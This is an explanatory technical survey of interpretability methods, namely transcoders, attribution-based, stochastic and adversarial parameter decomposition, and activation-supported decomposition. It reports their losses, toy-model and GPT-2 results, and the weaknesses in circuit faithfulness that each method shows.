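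For the prompt "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the model gave "eat" a probability of 0.98. Keeping only eleven MLP neurons and setting the rest to zero preserved 95% of that probability. The eleven include neurons for the last few words, for a character's hunger and for verbs about eating. Multiplying the hunger neuron's activation by −5 sharply lowered the probability of "eat" and raised that of unrelated verbs such as "spin". Removing only the eleven neurons left 20% of the original probability, so other neurons can compensate slightly. For 14 of 15 further prompts, 50 or fewer neurons were enough to preserve 95% of the probability, and the median circuit had 12 neurons.

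These circuits needed no dictionary, but they come from a small model with sparsity built in. When the researchers trained an ordinary dense MLP to imitate the sparse one, each dense neuron mixed about 150 of the sparse neurons. This suggests why neuron circuits in ordinary models may be compact but still hard to read. A readable circuit can also be wrong. Another project trained transformers with mostly zero weights and extracted circuits from them. *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* replicates that project's main results but argues that the circuits don't match the models' true computations.

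The Sparse Transformer also gives the most direct measurement of how closely a transcoder recovers an MLP's own parts. The transcoder matched the neurons' output vectors much more closely than the SAE did, but its average cosine similarity was only 0.709, an angle of about 45 degrees. The best match among the same number of random directions would have a cosine similarity of roughly 0.24.

The transcoder had the same size and sparsity as the MLP, so it could have learned a near-copy of it. Its reconstruction error was just 1%, but on average its latents matched the MLP's neurons only loosely. That average could hide many close matches alongside neurons the transcoder missed, and the comparison covers a single layer. Still, in this case, where the right answer is known, very accurate reconstruction did not mean the transcoder had found the model's own units.

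### Mixtures of linear transforms

Some of the mismatch may come from what a transcoder latent is able to represent. Whenever a latent fires, it adds the same vector, scaled up or down. A sparse mixture of linear transforms, one proposed alternative, lets each active unit apply a small matrix to the input:

MLP(x) ≈ Σ_t g_t(x) T_t x,

where g_t(x) is a gate that is zero for most units on any one input, and T_t is that unit's matrix.

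Suppose a layer represents numbers as points on a circle and adds to them by rotating the circle. A transcoder would have to cover the circle with many latents, each handling a short arc, much like the lookup tables in the addition graphs. One gated rotation matrix could instead perform the whole operation, which in principle would preserve the kind of geometric structure that Lindsey and colleagues say transcoders can "shatter".

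The drawback is that a researcher has to interpret a matrix instead of one input direction and one output direction. As with a transcoder, a low reconstruction error would not prove that the mechanism is the right one. In August 2025, Lindsey and colleagues listed the advantages and disadvantages of these mixtures as an open question.

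## Decomposing weights instead of activations: the first two methods, 2025

A transcoder learns new weights that imitate a network's, so it can match the network's outputs using steps the network doesn't use. In January 2025, two months before Anthropic published its attribution graphs, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, proposed splitting up the network's own weights instead. Their paper, *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, wrote the weights as a sum of parts, only a few of which the network needs for any one input.

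The group knew SAEs well. Lee Sharkey, a co-founder of Apollo and one of the paper's authors, is best known for his early work on them, according to a 2025 interview with him on the podcast AXRP (episode 41). By June 2025, when the second method appeared, Sharkey, Lucius Bushnaq and Dan Braun were at Goodfire, although Bushnaq and Braun had done most of their work on it at Apollo.

### The case for weights

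An SAE compresses a dataset of activations. Braun and colleagues regard activations as the result of a network's mechanisms, and they wanted to compress those mechanisms instead. For example, a layer that multiplies every input by the same matrix has only one mechanism, but feature splitting lets a transcoder trained on it keep adding narrower latents. These latents reflect groupings in the text rather than steps in the layer.

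Their second complaint is that "feature" has no satisfactory definition. If any function of the input counts, "cat or car" is as good a feature as "cat". If a feature has to be interpretable, a network can't have features for concepts that people lack. A third proposal defines a feature as a property to which a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron, but this defines something in one network by reference to another.

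Braun and colleagues suggest that a feature is a property of the input that activates a particular mechanism. "Cat or car" then counts as a feature only if the network has a mechanism for that combination. This requires a definition of "mechanism", which they base on the shortest description of what the network does on each input. Researchers must still choose a constant that determines how readily two parts that usually act together merge into one. Depending on the constant, the results range from parts that are as simple as possible to a single part containing the whole network.

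SAEs also handle multidimensional features badly. Some representations seem to fill a plane or a larger space, but an SAE latent has only one direction, and the method treats each latent as a separate unit, ignoring how their directions relate. In earlier work, a latent for Einstein pointed in a similar direction to latents for physics, Germany and famous people. Braun and colleagues argue that the Einstein latent lies near the physics latents because the network applies the same physics-related mechanisms to them all. A part of the weights can act on several dimensions at once, so it could in principle capture an entire mechanism of this kind. The researchers had no evidence for this from a language model.

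### Attribution-based parameter decomposition

The first method, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), puts all of a network's weights into one long vector θ*. It learns C vectors of the same length, P₁ to P_C, which the paper calls parameter components. Each is a complete set of weights for the network, though many of its entries may be close to zero. The components must add up to θ*, each should be as simple as possible, and the network should need as few of them as possible on each input.

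The first loss enforces the sum:

L_faithfulness = Σ_i (θ*_i − Σ_c P_{c,i})².

"Faithfulness" here concerns the weights themselves, whereas Marks and colleagues used the word for how much of a behaviour a circuit reproduces.

The next step is to find out which components an input uses. Testing every combination of removals would take far too many runs, so APD estimates the effect of removing each component from a gradient. For a network with a single output f, the attribution of component c is

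A_c(x) = |∇_θ f(x) · P_c|,

and for several outputs it is the root mean square of these values. If the gradient with respect to two weights is (3, 0), the component (0.5, 0) has an attribution of 1.5 and the component (0, 2) has an attribution of 0. APD keeps the components with the highest attributions, on average k per input across a batch. It adds them up to get a reduced set of weights κ(x), runs the network again with those weights alone, and measures how far the output has moved:

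L_minimality = D(f(x, θ*), f(x, κ(x))).

D is a distance such as the squared error. In some experiments, the researchers also made the second run match some of the network's hidden activations, because the components could otherwise produce the same output through a different computation.

For simplicity, APD favours matrices of low rank. A rank-one matrix reads one direction of its input and writes one direction of its output, and a matrix of higher rank combines several such pairs. Rank has no useful gradient, so the loss penalises the strengths of the pairs, the singular values λ, in the active components:

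L_simplicity = Σ_{active c} Σ_m |λ_{c,m}|^p, with p at most 1.

The full loss is L_faithfulness + βL_minimality + αL_simplicity.

Components can add up to the real weights without explaining how the network works. Suppose a network multiplies its input by a single weight of 3. The components 3, 3 and −3 have the right sum, and the first one gives the right output by itself, but we learn nothing about the network from them. Braun and colleagues describe the general case, in which most of the components solve the task in ways unrelated to the network and the last one makes up the difference between their sum and the real weights. The error terms of a local replacement model compensate for its mistakes in the same way.

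They therefore set a stricter condition that removing any combination of the inactive components, partly or wholly, should not change the output. The example fails this condition because keeping the first component and half of the second gives a weight of 4.5. APD does not check the condition directly, and the gradient attributions are only a rough substitute for doing so.

### Toy networks, cost and tuning

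Braun and colleagues tested APD on small networks whose mechanisms they thought they knew. One network squeezes five inputs, each usually zero, into two dimensions and then reconstructs them:

x̂ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b).

When only one input is on, only one column of W matters, so the right answer is five components with one column each. APD found all five, and their directions were almost exact, but they were about 11% too short. In a larger version, with 40 inputs and ten dimensions, the components were 6.5% too short. Singular value decomposition, a standard way to split a matrix into rank-one parts, could find at most two components in the smaller network because W writes to only two dimensions.

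A second network has 100 inputs and computes x_i + ReLU(x_i) for each with only 50 neurons, so the functions have to share neurons. APD learned a component for each of the 100 functions. When the researchers switched off a random half of the components, the output changed a great deal if those for the active inputs were among them and barely changed otherwise. Some components also contained part of a second function. In a third network, which spread the 50 neurons over two layers, components extended across both layers, but more of them mixed two functions.

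APD needed too much compute and memory for larger models, since every component is as big as the network. GPT-2 small has about 124 million weights, so 1,000 components for it would hold 124 billion numbers. Braun and colleagues considered APD suitable only for toy models, but they argue that SAEs for every layer might need as much compute or more, since nobody knows how large the dictionaries should be.

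APD was also hard to tune, especially in the choice of k. In the network with 100 inputs, one input is on at a time on average, but with k = 1 some batches have more active inputs than active components, and APD packed two functions into one component. The researchers settled on k = 1.28, which leaves spare components in most batches, and APD then spread some functions over several components. They could recognise both errors because they knew what to look for, but nobody would know the right k beforehand for a language model.

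### Random ablation in place of attribution

Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, kept these aims but replaced most of the machinery. Stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD) splits each weight matrix separately into rank-one matrices called subcomponents:

W ≈ Σ_c U_c V_cᵀ.

A subcomponent multiplies U_c by the dot product of its input with V_c, rather like a transcoder latent without the nonlinearity. For a 768-by-768 matrix, each subcomponent has 1,536 numbers, whereas a full matrix has 589,824. A matrix can have more subcomponents than its rank, so the method can still separate mechanisms in superposition. A mechanism that has rank above one or spans several layers appears as a group of subcomponents that are active together.

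Each subcomponent has a causal importance g for each input, a number from 0 to 1 that indicates how far one can ablate the subcomponent on that input without changing the network's output. Measuring g directly would be intractable, so SPD trains a very small MLP for each subcomponent to predict it from the dot product of V_c with the vector entering the matrix.

During training, SPD multiplies each subcomponent by a random mask

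m = g + (1 − g)r,

where r is uniform between 0 and 1. If g = 0.2 and r = 0.5, then m = 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6, so the subcomponent acts at 60% of its full strength. Other draws put m anywhere from 0.2 to 1. A subcomponent with g = 1 always stays at full strength, while one with g = 0 can take any strength down to nothing.

With these masks, the matrix becomes W′ = Σ m_c U_c V_cᵀ, and the loss is

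L = L_faithfulness + β₁D(f(x, W′), f(x, W)) + β₂L_layerwise + β₃Σ|g_c|^p.

The layerwise term makes the same comparison while masking only one matrix at a time, which gives a less noisy signal. The last term keeps the importances low. Without it, training could set every g to 1, ablate nothing and match the output perfectly. If training sets g too low for a subcomponent that the network needs, some masks weaken that subcomponent and the output error rises.

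Bushnaq and colleagues replace attribution with random masks, which directly test the effect of ablating a component. They drop attribution because a gradient can be a very poor estimate of that effect, as it was for the neuron that computes ReLU(x − 1). In APD the error also compounds, because a wrong attribution selects the wrong component, and training then adapts that component to the input.

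The masks also test subcomponents in combination. If either of two subcomponents can replace the other, they can't both have an importance of 0, because some draws remove most of both. Chen and colleagues' test missed this kind of redundancy because it substituted one latent at a time. The masks also expose the false decomposition into 3, 3 and −3. If only the first component has an importance of 1, masks of 0.5 and 0.1 on the others give 3 + 1.5 − 0.3 = 4.2 instead of 3.

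Training is also more stable. A subcomponent with an importance of 0 is usually still partly on, so it receives a gradient and can recover if that importance is wrong, whereas APD trained only the components it had selected. There is also no k to choose. Because the penalty applies to g, not to the size of the weights, subcomponents don't shrink as APD's components did.

However, if 50 unimportant subcomponents receive independent random masks, the chance that all 50 masks fall below 0.1 is 10⁻⁵⁰. Training will therefore practically never test the network with all of them nearly off, even though a short explanation has to work under that condition.

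### What the second method recovered

The table compares the two methods on the networks that compress many inputs into a few dimensions. Bushnaq and colleagues inserted an identity matrix, which leaves its input unchanged, in the middle of two of these networks. The first figure is the average cosine similarity between the true columns of W and the closest learned ones, and the second is the ratio of their lengths. A perfect score on both is 1.

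| Network | APD | SPD |
|---|---|---|
| 5 inputs, 2 dimensions | 0.998, 0.893 | 1.000, 0.993 |
| 40 inputs, 10 dimensions | 0.996, 0.935 | 1.000, 1.010 |
| 5 inputs, 2 dimensions, identity | Not recovered | 1.000, 0.992 |
| 40 inputs, 10 dimensions, identity | Not recovered | 1.000, 1.031 |

The identity matrix tests the claim that splitting weights avoids feature splitting. A transcoder could give this layer a latent for each of the five inputs, or for combinations of them. SPD had 20 subcomponents available in the smaller network but used only two for the identity matrix, the minimum for a matrix of rank two. This is because of the sum condition. If the five input directions form a regular pentagon and five subcomponents each pass one direction at full strength, the subcomponents add up to 2.5 times the identity matrix, so they are not a valid decomposition. The result supports the argument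 from the linear layer, but only in the simplest case, and a nonlinear layer could be harder.

SPD also corrected an APD result on the network with 100 inputs and 50 neurons. Both methods split the matrix leading into the neurons into one part per input. APD split the matrix leading out of them the same way, but SPD found 50 subcomponents there that were active together on almost every input. These are in effect one mechanism of rank 50 that copies the neurons' outputs back to the residual stream. Bushnaq and colleagues think APD was wrong here because of a badly chosen k.

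They are probably right, since SPD's parts match the network's weights more closely and don't mix functions. But they admit they had been unsure what the right answer was for this matrix. The first paper had counted APD's answer as a success, so the "ground truth" in this test was partly what the researchers expected.

SPD also decomposed a three-layer network with 51 neurons in total, whereas APD had struggled with networks deeper than two layers. The results for the deeper networks varied with the random seed.

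SPD's results still depended on the choice of β₃. When it was too low, several subcomponents served the same input. When it was too high, the importances fell well below 1 and the rank-50 mechanism broke into roughly one piece per input, much as it had in APD. Bushnaq and colleagues found SPD far less sensitive to β₃ than APD was to k. For networks whose mechanisms are unknown, they suggest inserting a known one, such as an identity matrix, and checking whether SPD recovers it. Subcomponents also have to be grouped into mechanisms. The researchers could do this by eye, but a real network would need an algorithm. Because SPD's basic units are one-dimensional again, it postpones the problem of multidimensional mechanisms, which had helped motivate the move to weights.

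### Does the 100-function network compute in superposition?

The network with 50 neurons and 100 functions matters more than the other toy models because it seems to compute more functions than it has neurons. Computing in superposition means sharing neurons among many functions and relying on few of those functions being needed at once. The five-input network only stores features in superposition.

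Braun and colleagues already suspected that the network's solution depends less on sparse inputs than computation in superposition should. Their experiments did not settle the matter, so they called what the network does "compressed computation". They had given it a residual stream of 1,000 dimensions because at that width it outperformed a simple baseline that computes 50 of the functions exactly and ignores the rest. Narrower streams caused more interference and worse performance. Even with the wide stream, an input of 1 produced an output of about 1.6 instead of the correct value of 2.

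Jai Bhagat and three colleagues took a firmer position in the title of a 2025 post, *Compressed Computation Is (Probably) Not Computation in Superposition*. One of those colleagues, Stefan Heimersheim, was also one of the APD paper's first authors. Shi and colleagues devote a section of their survey to the dispute.

If Bhagat and colleagues are right, the decompositions could still be correct. SPD's parts match the network's weights whether or not the computation counts as superposition, and they separate functions that share neurons. But the experiment would be much weaker evidence that either method can separate computation in superposition, which researchers expect to find in language models.

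### An induction circuit and two facts in GPT-2 small

None of these toy models was a transformer. Christensen and Smith (2025), in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, extended SPD to transformers and changed how it predicts causal importance. In "Sat by the river bank, the bank manager", the second "bank" matters more for what follows, but a predictor that processes one position at a time may give both the same importance. They added a small attention network so that the prediction can use the other tokens. They also added a run with every mask at its minimum, m = g, a case that random draws almost never reach.

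The toy model was a two-layer transformer with one attention head per layer and no MLPs. A special token appears twice in a sequence of 64 tokens, the second time at the end, and the model has to predict the token that followed its first appearance. In the known solution, the first layer's head stores information about the special token at the position after it. At the last position, the second layer's head uses that information to find the token that followed and copy it.

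SPD recovered this circuit. It used one subcomponent in each query and key matrix and in the first layer's value matrix, and almost all were active only at the positions where the circuit needs them. The second layer's value matrix used 11, probably because it must represent the identity of one of 128 possible tokens. The decomposition reproduced the model's output closely, but its attention pattern in the first layer differed noticeably from the original (a KL divergence of 0.385, against 0.002 in the second layer). The difference may lie at positions that don't affect the answer.

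Christensen and Smith then decomposed GPT-2 small using only two sentences, "Kobe Bryant plays the sport of basketball" and "Tiger Woods plays the sport of golf". With so little text, SPD can find a shortcut in which a few subcomponents in the last layer write "golf" directly and all the others have an importance of 0. The unused weights can absorb the difference between these subcomponents and the original weights. To discourage this, they added losses computed with only a random subset of layers replaced by their decomposed versions, so a shortcut can't depend on all the other layers being replaced too.

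They found 96 active subcomponents. Three of them, all in the first MLP, were each specific to one athlete. One was active on "obe" (the end of "Kobe"), one on "Bryant" and one on "Woods". When the researchers removed one athlete's directions from GPT-2's own weights, the probability of that athlete's sport fell sharply. The sentence about the other athlete was largely unaffected, as were 100 unrelated facts. GPT-2 still completed "The most famous athlete in golf is" with "Tiger Woods", so the edit had removed only the link from athlete to sport.

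These are precise edits to the weights of a real language model. Christensen and Smith also suggest that they may have found where GPT-2 stores the facts, but a result in their appendix indicates that a successful edit doesn't show where a fact is stored. Using another method, they could edit the Bryant fact in any of the first six MLPs, yet GPT-2 still produced the fact after they switched off the layer where editing worked best. They could not run the same check on the first MLP, because switching it off destroys the model.

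The experiment is also relevant to the complaint that SAEs describe their dataset, because causal importance depends on the inputs too. A decomposition trained on two sentences can only show which weights the model needs for those sentences. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) kept the learned causal importance when it extended the approach to a full language model.

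## Decomposing a whole language model: adversarial parameter decomposition, 2026

By the end of 2025, parameter decomposition had worked on toy networks and on the weights that GPT-2 small needs for two sentences about athletes. In May 2026, a team of eight, including all three designers of stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD), published a version for a whole language model. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* splits every attention and MLP matrix of a small transformer into rank-one subcomponents and learns how important each one is on each input, as SPD did. The new method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), differs from SPD mainly in how it tests whether a subcomponent is unimportant.

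### Parts that cancel

Suppose that on some input, subcomponent A raises the score of the word "her" by 2 and subcomponent B lowers it by 2. Removing both leaves the score unchanged, so a test that removes all the supposedly unimportant parts together would wrongly count both as unimportant. But removing only A lowers the score by 2, and removing only B raises it by 2, so editing just one of them would change the model's behaviour.

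VPD therefore keeps the stricter requirement of the earlier methods, that researchers can remove the unimportant parts in any combination.

In the team's extreme example, a lookup table passes the weaker test. The table has a separate component for each training text, which is important only for that text and has weights chosen to give the right output. One more component makes up the difference between the sum of these components and the network's real weights, as −3 did when 3 was split into 3, 3 and −3. One could build such a table without looking inside the network. The table fails the stricter requirement because the output goes wrong when some components besides the one for the current text stay on.

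The requirement also means that explanations of single inputs can be combined. If one set of subcomponents accounts for the output on one text and another set accounts for the output on a second text, a network containing both sets should give the right output on both. Without this requirement, a researcher could explain each of a thousand prompts well and have no way to combine the explanations.

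### Masks from an adversary

SPD tests combinations with random masks, which almost never reach the worst cases. When the decomposition was trained with random masks alone, an optimiser could find masks that made the decomposed model perform worse than random guessing.

VPD adds such an optimiser to the training. It keeps SPD's masks, m = g + (1 − g)r, where g is the causal importance, and half of the reconstruction loss still uses random values of r. For the other half, gradient ascent adjusts r to maximise the KL divergence between the masked model's next-token probabilities and the original model's, while the subcomponents and their importances are trained to reduce it. To save compute, VPD carries one set of r values over from each batch of text to the next and updates it three times per batch. The evaluation of a finished decomposition instead starts a new search on each batch and uses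 the same r values for every text in the batch.

An unrestricted adversary would be too strong. Suppose 100 circuits are idle on some input, but half of them each add +0.01 of noise and the other half each add −0.01, so the total is zero. If the adversary switches off only the negative ones, the remaining noise is 50 × 0.01 = 0.5, which may change the output even though the decomposition has no real fault. The sign of each circuit's noise varies from text to text, so an adversary that has to use one setting for a whole batch can't exploit this as easily.

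The subcomponents of a matrix don't add up exactly to the original. VPD keeps the difference as an extra part and fixes its importance at 0, which lets the adversary switch it on or off as well. This makes the decomposition less likely to leave necessary computation in that extra part.

### A penalty for doing two jobs

Even a rank-one matrix can take part in two unrelated computations. The team had seen subcomponents that seemed to have one role when their activation was strongly positive and another when it was strongly negative. The penalty on importances doesn't discourage this, because splitting such a subcomponent in two leaves the total the same. The model needs one half or the other wherever it needed the original.

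VPD adds a penalty that grows slightly faster than the number of positions at which the model needs a subcomponent:

L_frequency ∝ Σ_c s_c log₂(1 + s_c).

Here s_c is the sum of subcomponent c's importances over a batch, each raised to a power that makes the sum approximate a count. A subcomponent that the model needs at eight positions contributes 8 × log₂ 9 ≈ 25.4. Splitting it into two subcomponents, each needed at four positions, lowers the loss because together they contribute 2 × 4 × log₂ 5 ≈ 18.6.

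VPD's masks discourage feature splitting, even though this incentive is similar to the one that causes it in SAEs. If a general mechanism splits into ten narrow pieces and only one has an importance of 1, the masks will often leave several of the others on, and the combined output will be too large and point in the wrong direction.

The full loss is

L = β₁L_adversarial + β₂L_random + β₃L_importance + β₄L_frequency + β₅L_remainder,

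where the last term is the mean squared size of the remainder's weights. The team settled on the form of the frequency penalty largely by trial and error, and isn't confident that any of the terms is the best choice.

VPD also replaces SPD's small importance predictors with a single eight-layer transformer. It reads the activations entering every matrix at every token position, including later positions that the language model has no access to. Its stated dimensions imply more than 500 million weights, about eight times as many as the model it helps to explain, which is awkward for a method that aims at short explanations. However, the masks limit how the predictor can influence the output. An importance sets only a minimum strength for a subcomponent, so the predictor can't produce the right output by holding subcomponents at carefully chosen lower strengths.

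### How much of the model the parts reproduce

The team trained its own target model on the Pile. The model has four layers, six attention heads per layer and 67 million parameters, of which about 28 million lie outside the token embeddings. VPD had 38,912 subcomponents available to decompose the model's 24 attention and MLP matrices, and used 9,972. On average, 205 of these, or about 2%, have an importance above zero at a given token position.

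The table shows how well the model predicts text using only its subcomponents, without the remainder. The last column converts each loss into the share of its training compute that the original model needed to reach the same loss.

| Subcomponents kept | Prediction loss | Training compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All, at full strength | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Random masks | 2.84 | 26.9% |
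| Importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Importance above 0.1 | 2.95 | 11.3% |
| All, scaled by importance | 2.99 | 9.4% |
| Importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

The loss of 2.72 only shows that the subcomponents nearly add up to the original weights. For a short explanation, the relevant row is the one for importances above zero, which keeps only about 205 subcomponents per position. That version predicts text about as well as the original model did after an eighth of its training.

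This may be a harsh measure of a rise in loss from 2.71 to 2.94, because late in training a small improvement takes a lot of compute. OpenAI researchers reported 10% when they replaced a single layer of GPT-4 with an SAE of 16 million latents. VPD gets 8 to 27% under masking while replacing all the attention and MLP matrices in its target model. But the two models differ enormously in size, and the measure depends on how efficiently each was trained, as the VPD team points out.

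Robustness is a more serious weakness, because removing some combinations of supposedly unimportant subcomponents still wrecks the model. With 20 steps of search, the adversary produced a KL divergence of 0.83 from the original model, rising to 1.35 after 40 steps, 3.84 after 80, 25.3 after 160 and 40.2 after 320. A model that gave equal probability to all 50,277 tokens in the vocabulary would have a divergence of at most 10.8, so after 160 steps the masked model is giving high probability to the wrong tokens.

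The team suspects that decompositions could be made much more robust but has no satisfying answer to how much robustness they need. It suggests that researchers consider which ablations they might realistically perform, and on which texts. For now, whether a subcomponent counts as unimportant depends partly on how hard the adversary searches.

### Against transcoders

The team trained per-layer and cross-layer transcoders on the same model and replaced all four MLPs at once with each kind of decomposition. With the usual training objectives, VPD increased prediction loss less than the transcoders did at the same sparsity. This held whether the team measured sparsity by counting active units per module, adjusting that count for units that write to several layers, or counting all the parameters in the active units.

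However, VPD trains on the model's final output, while transcoders normally train on each MLP's output. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* concedes that this makes the comparison somewhat unfair. The team therefore trained another set of transcoders on the final output, and VPD no longer had a clear advantage. The best per-layer transcoders, when evaluated the same way they were trained, raised the loss by as little as 0.18, compared with 0.32 to 0.42 for VPD.

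VPD's remaining advantage is that its loss is more stable when the input to the replacements changes. When every MLP has a replacement, each one can read either the original residual stream or a stream altered by the errors of earlier replacements. Per-layer transcoders trained on the original stream raised the loss by 2.9 to 3.5 when they read the altered one. Those trained on the altered stream raised it by 1.6 to 2.2 when they read the original. VPD raised it by 0.32 to 0.42 with either stream, and also when the team replaced one MLP at a time.

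A transcoder that works only with the errors it trained on has evidently learned to compensate for them as well as imitate its MLP. This is good evidence against training transcoders on the final output, but weaker evidence against ordinary transcoders, which train on each MLP separately. VPD also had some advantage in all of these tests, because its training masks random subsets of the matrices, which creates similar conditions.

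VPD's subcomponents were not clearly easier to interpret than ordinary transcoder latents. In the test, a language model had to pick out the one passage that didn't activate a unit from among several that did, with a 20% chance of guessing correctly. The subcomponents scored about as well as the latents, but only after the team ignored importances below 0.1. The team defends this cut-off on the grounds that removing those weak importances hardly affects the decomposed model's predictions (a loss of 2.95 instead of 2.94).

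The results on feature splitting are stronger. The team trained VPD with 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 times as many available subcomponents as in the main run, and each time it used between 6,500 and 7,000 of them. This count is lower than 9,972 because it leaves out subcomponents that fire less than once in a million tokens. The transcoders used nearly all their latents, whether the dictionary held about 4,000 or 32,000. In the smaller per-layer dictionary, 57% of latents had more than one close match in the larger one, a sign that they had split. The corresponding figure for VPD was 2.7%.

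That last comparison may make VPD look better than it is, because its subcomponents generally match poorly between runs. If few have even one close match in another run, very few will have two. Across random seeds, a subcomponent's read and write vectors had average cosine similarities of 0.52 and 0.48 with their closest counterparts in another run, compared with 0.81 for ordinary per-layer transcoders and 0.61 for cross-layer transcoders. Although VPD finds a stable number of subcomponents, it doesn't reliably find the same ones in each run.

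SAEs have been criticized because their latents change from one training run to the next, and VPD is less consistent across runs than ordinary transcoders. The team doubts that this measure deserves much weight, because a network might have many equally faithful decompositions, and then no method should be expected to find the same one every time. That could be true, but it would undercut the idea of a network's "ground truth" mechanisms, which toy models had been used to test.

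### Attention spread across heads

Unlike a transcoder, VPD decomposes the query and key matrices that produce attention patterns, and its subcomponents can extend across all the heads in a layer. A head's attention score then splits into pairs of subcomponents, much as it can split into pairs of latents. For reading from position t′ while processing position t, the score is, apart from a constant scale,

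Σ_i Σ_j (x_t · v_i)(u_iᵀ R u_j)(x_t′ · v_j),

where i runs over the query subcomponents and j over the key subcomponents. The vectors v_i and v_j are what they read from the residual stream x. The vectors u_i and u_j are what they write for this head, and R is a fixed rotation that depends on the distance between the two positions.

The second layer of this model uses only 15 query and 48 key subcomponents, so it has 720 possible query-key pairs, each with its own strength in every head.

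One pair of query and key subcomponents accounts for much of the layer's attention to recent tokens. Both are active on almost all tokens (96.7% and 99.8%), and they interact strongly at short distances in several heads. Earlier researchers would have called one of these heads the "previous token head" because it puts about 60% of its attention on the token before. Removing the query subcomponent sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended to them. Removing any other query subcomponent made no visible difference.

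The same query subcomponent also pairs with a key subcomponent for punctuation, brackets and line breaks. This pair directs attention to the last boundary in the text, at different distances in different heads. In a third case, a query subcomponent responds to most verbs like "is" and "seems", but it usually matters only after words such as "it" and "there", which activate the matching keys. This mechanism is rather crude and sometimes links a verb to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence.

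The ablation makes the first case convincing, but the evidence for the other two comes mostly from the weights and from examples of attention patterns. Still, these results explain part of how attention patterns are computed, and the explanation doesn't depend on treating each head as a separate unit.

### Six subcomponents or 150

Given "The princess lost", the model predicts "her" with a probability of 0.586. To find which subcomponents were responsible, the team kept them fixed and learned new importances for this prompt, as low as possible while keeping "her" likely. The usual approach, which sets the masks equal to the importances, kept six subcomponents. A stricter approach, which uses random and adversarial masks, kept 150.

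| Masks used to test the graph | "her", 6 subcomponents | "her", 150 subcomponents |
|---|---|---|
| Equal to the importances | 0.895 | 1.000 |
| Random | 0.969 | 0.999 |
| Adversarial | below 0.0005 | 0.443 |

Four of the six use attention in the last layer to give the next position the information that "princess" is female. The other two respond to the verb "lost" and promote pronouns. They still produce "her" when the prompt says "lady" instead of "princess", and they are the most influential parts of the larger graph. Removing one of them from the original model changes its top prediction to "his".

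But these six subcomponents are far from a full account. An adversary that can partly restore the discarded subcomponents lowers the probability of "her" almost to zero. According to the team, the six can promote "her" but can't suppress other parts of the network that promote different words.

A second example supports the same point with a change to the original model. After an opening angle bracket and "u , v", the model predicts a closing angle bracket with a probability of 0.547. The strict graph for this prediction has 158 subcomponents and the usual one has 14. When the team removed the strict graph's second-layer attention outputs at the last position from the original model, the probability fell to 0.015. Removing them from the graph lowered it to 0.021 under adversarial masks but left it at about 1.000 under the usual masks, which therefore missed a step that the model needs.

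The team believes the problem affects a large share of earlier work on circuits, because many methods find a subnetwork by searching for a mask and then test it with everything else removed. For example, Marks and colleagues compute their faithfulness score for SAE circuits with all the nodes outside the circuit fixed at their average values at the same time. Some of those circuits are therefore probably incomplete in the same way, though the team did not test any.

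The small graphs often predict the target word more confidently than the model does, which the team takes as further evidence against them. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the 150-part graph does the same, raising the probability of "her" from 0.586 to 1.000. Both graphs are overconfident because the searches that found them reward a high probability for "her" rather than a match with the model's original probability. The larger graph is also less robust than it appears in the table, since the adversary took only four steps.

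Robustness also makes the graphs much harder to read. The team traced the two main routes through the 150 subcomponents of the princess graph and did not try to explain the rest. For "The prince lost", the strict graph has 160 subcomponents, 95 of which also appear in the princess graph at the same positions. The small prince graph has six, which are less specific to gender. When the team ran the princess prompt with only those six, the model predicted "his", which suggests that the male pronoun is its default.

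The edges in these graphs come from gradients, so they have the same trouble with large changes as earlier methods. The influence of subcomponent c′ on subcomponent c is

(∂a_c/∂a_c′) × a_c′ × g_c′,

where a is a subcomponent's activation and the derivative excludes any route through other subcomponents. An edge shows how strongly one part influenced another on this prompt, but not the function that connects them. The team accepts that its graphs therefore trace the flow of information without fully explaining the computation.

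VPD can also group subcomponents into larger mechanisms, which SPD had left to visual inspection. The algorithm merges subcomponents when describing them together takes less information, which is mostly when they are active at the same time. One group combined subcomponents for opening angle brackets from the second and third layers. But the algorithm only considers activity at the same token position, so it could miss an induction mechanism whose query and key parts work at different positions. The team rarely used the groups because the subcomponents were readable on their own.

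### Editing one subcomponent

If a subcomponent really is part of the model's weights, a researcher should be able to change what it does by hand. The team tested this on emoticons. They found six subcomponents in the third layer's MLP that respond to the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)", but barely to a colon elsewhere. They replaced the write vector of one of these with the direction that promotes the letter "o". The edited model then tended to complete emoticons as surprised faces, ":o".

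For comparison, the team trained LoRAs, small low-rank changes to the same matrix, to do the same thing without changing other predictions. A LoRA trained on ten examples changed predictions within 20 tokens of an emoticon less than the manual edit did, but changed predictions in other text more. One trained on 947 examples changed both less than the manual edit did.

The result slightly understates VPD's usefulness, because the team used the subcomponent to find the LoRA's training examples. This was also the first kind of edit the team tried. But the team says it picked the task because the model had subcomponents devoted almost entirely to emoticons. The experiment shows that a person can make a predictable change through a single subcomponent, which might be useful when there is little training data, though ordinary fine-tuning did better with enough examples.

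### Tying weights back to activations

VPD evaluates a subcomponent deep inside the model mostly by its effect on the final output, a signal that has to pass through every later layer. *Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) argues that this makes the method hard to scale. The paper also objects that a weight matrix has many possible decompositions, and that the weights alone don't determine which one the model uses.

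Their alternative, activation-supported parameter decomposition (ASPD), trains an SAE and a weight decomposition together. Latent c of the SAE represents a feature of the residual stream and also serves as the switch for component c of the weight matrix. If latent 12 fires on names, component 12 is on at exactly the same tokens. For an input x, the decomposition gives

ŷ = Σ_c g_c (v_c · x) u_c,

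where g_c is 1 if latent c is active and 0 otherwise. Training minimises

‖y − ŷ‖² + λ‖r − r̂‖²,

where y is the matrix's true output, r is the residual stream vector and r̂ is the SAE's reconstruction of it. As in a BatchTopK SAE, a fixed average number of latents can be active.

This is very close to a transcoder. The main difference is that ASPD can use separate directions to determine whether a component is on and what it reads. A transcoder uses the same direction for both, and Cao and colleagues treat it as a special case of their method.

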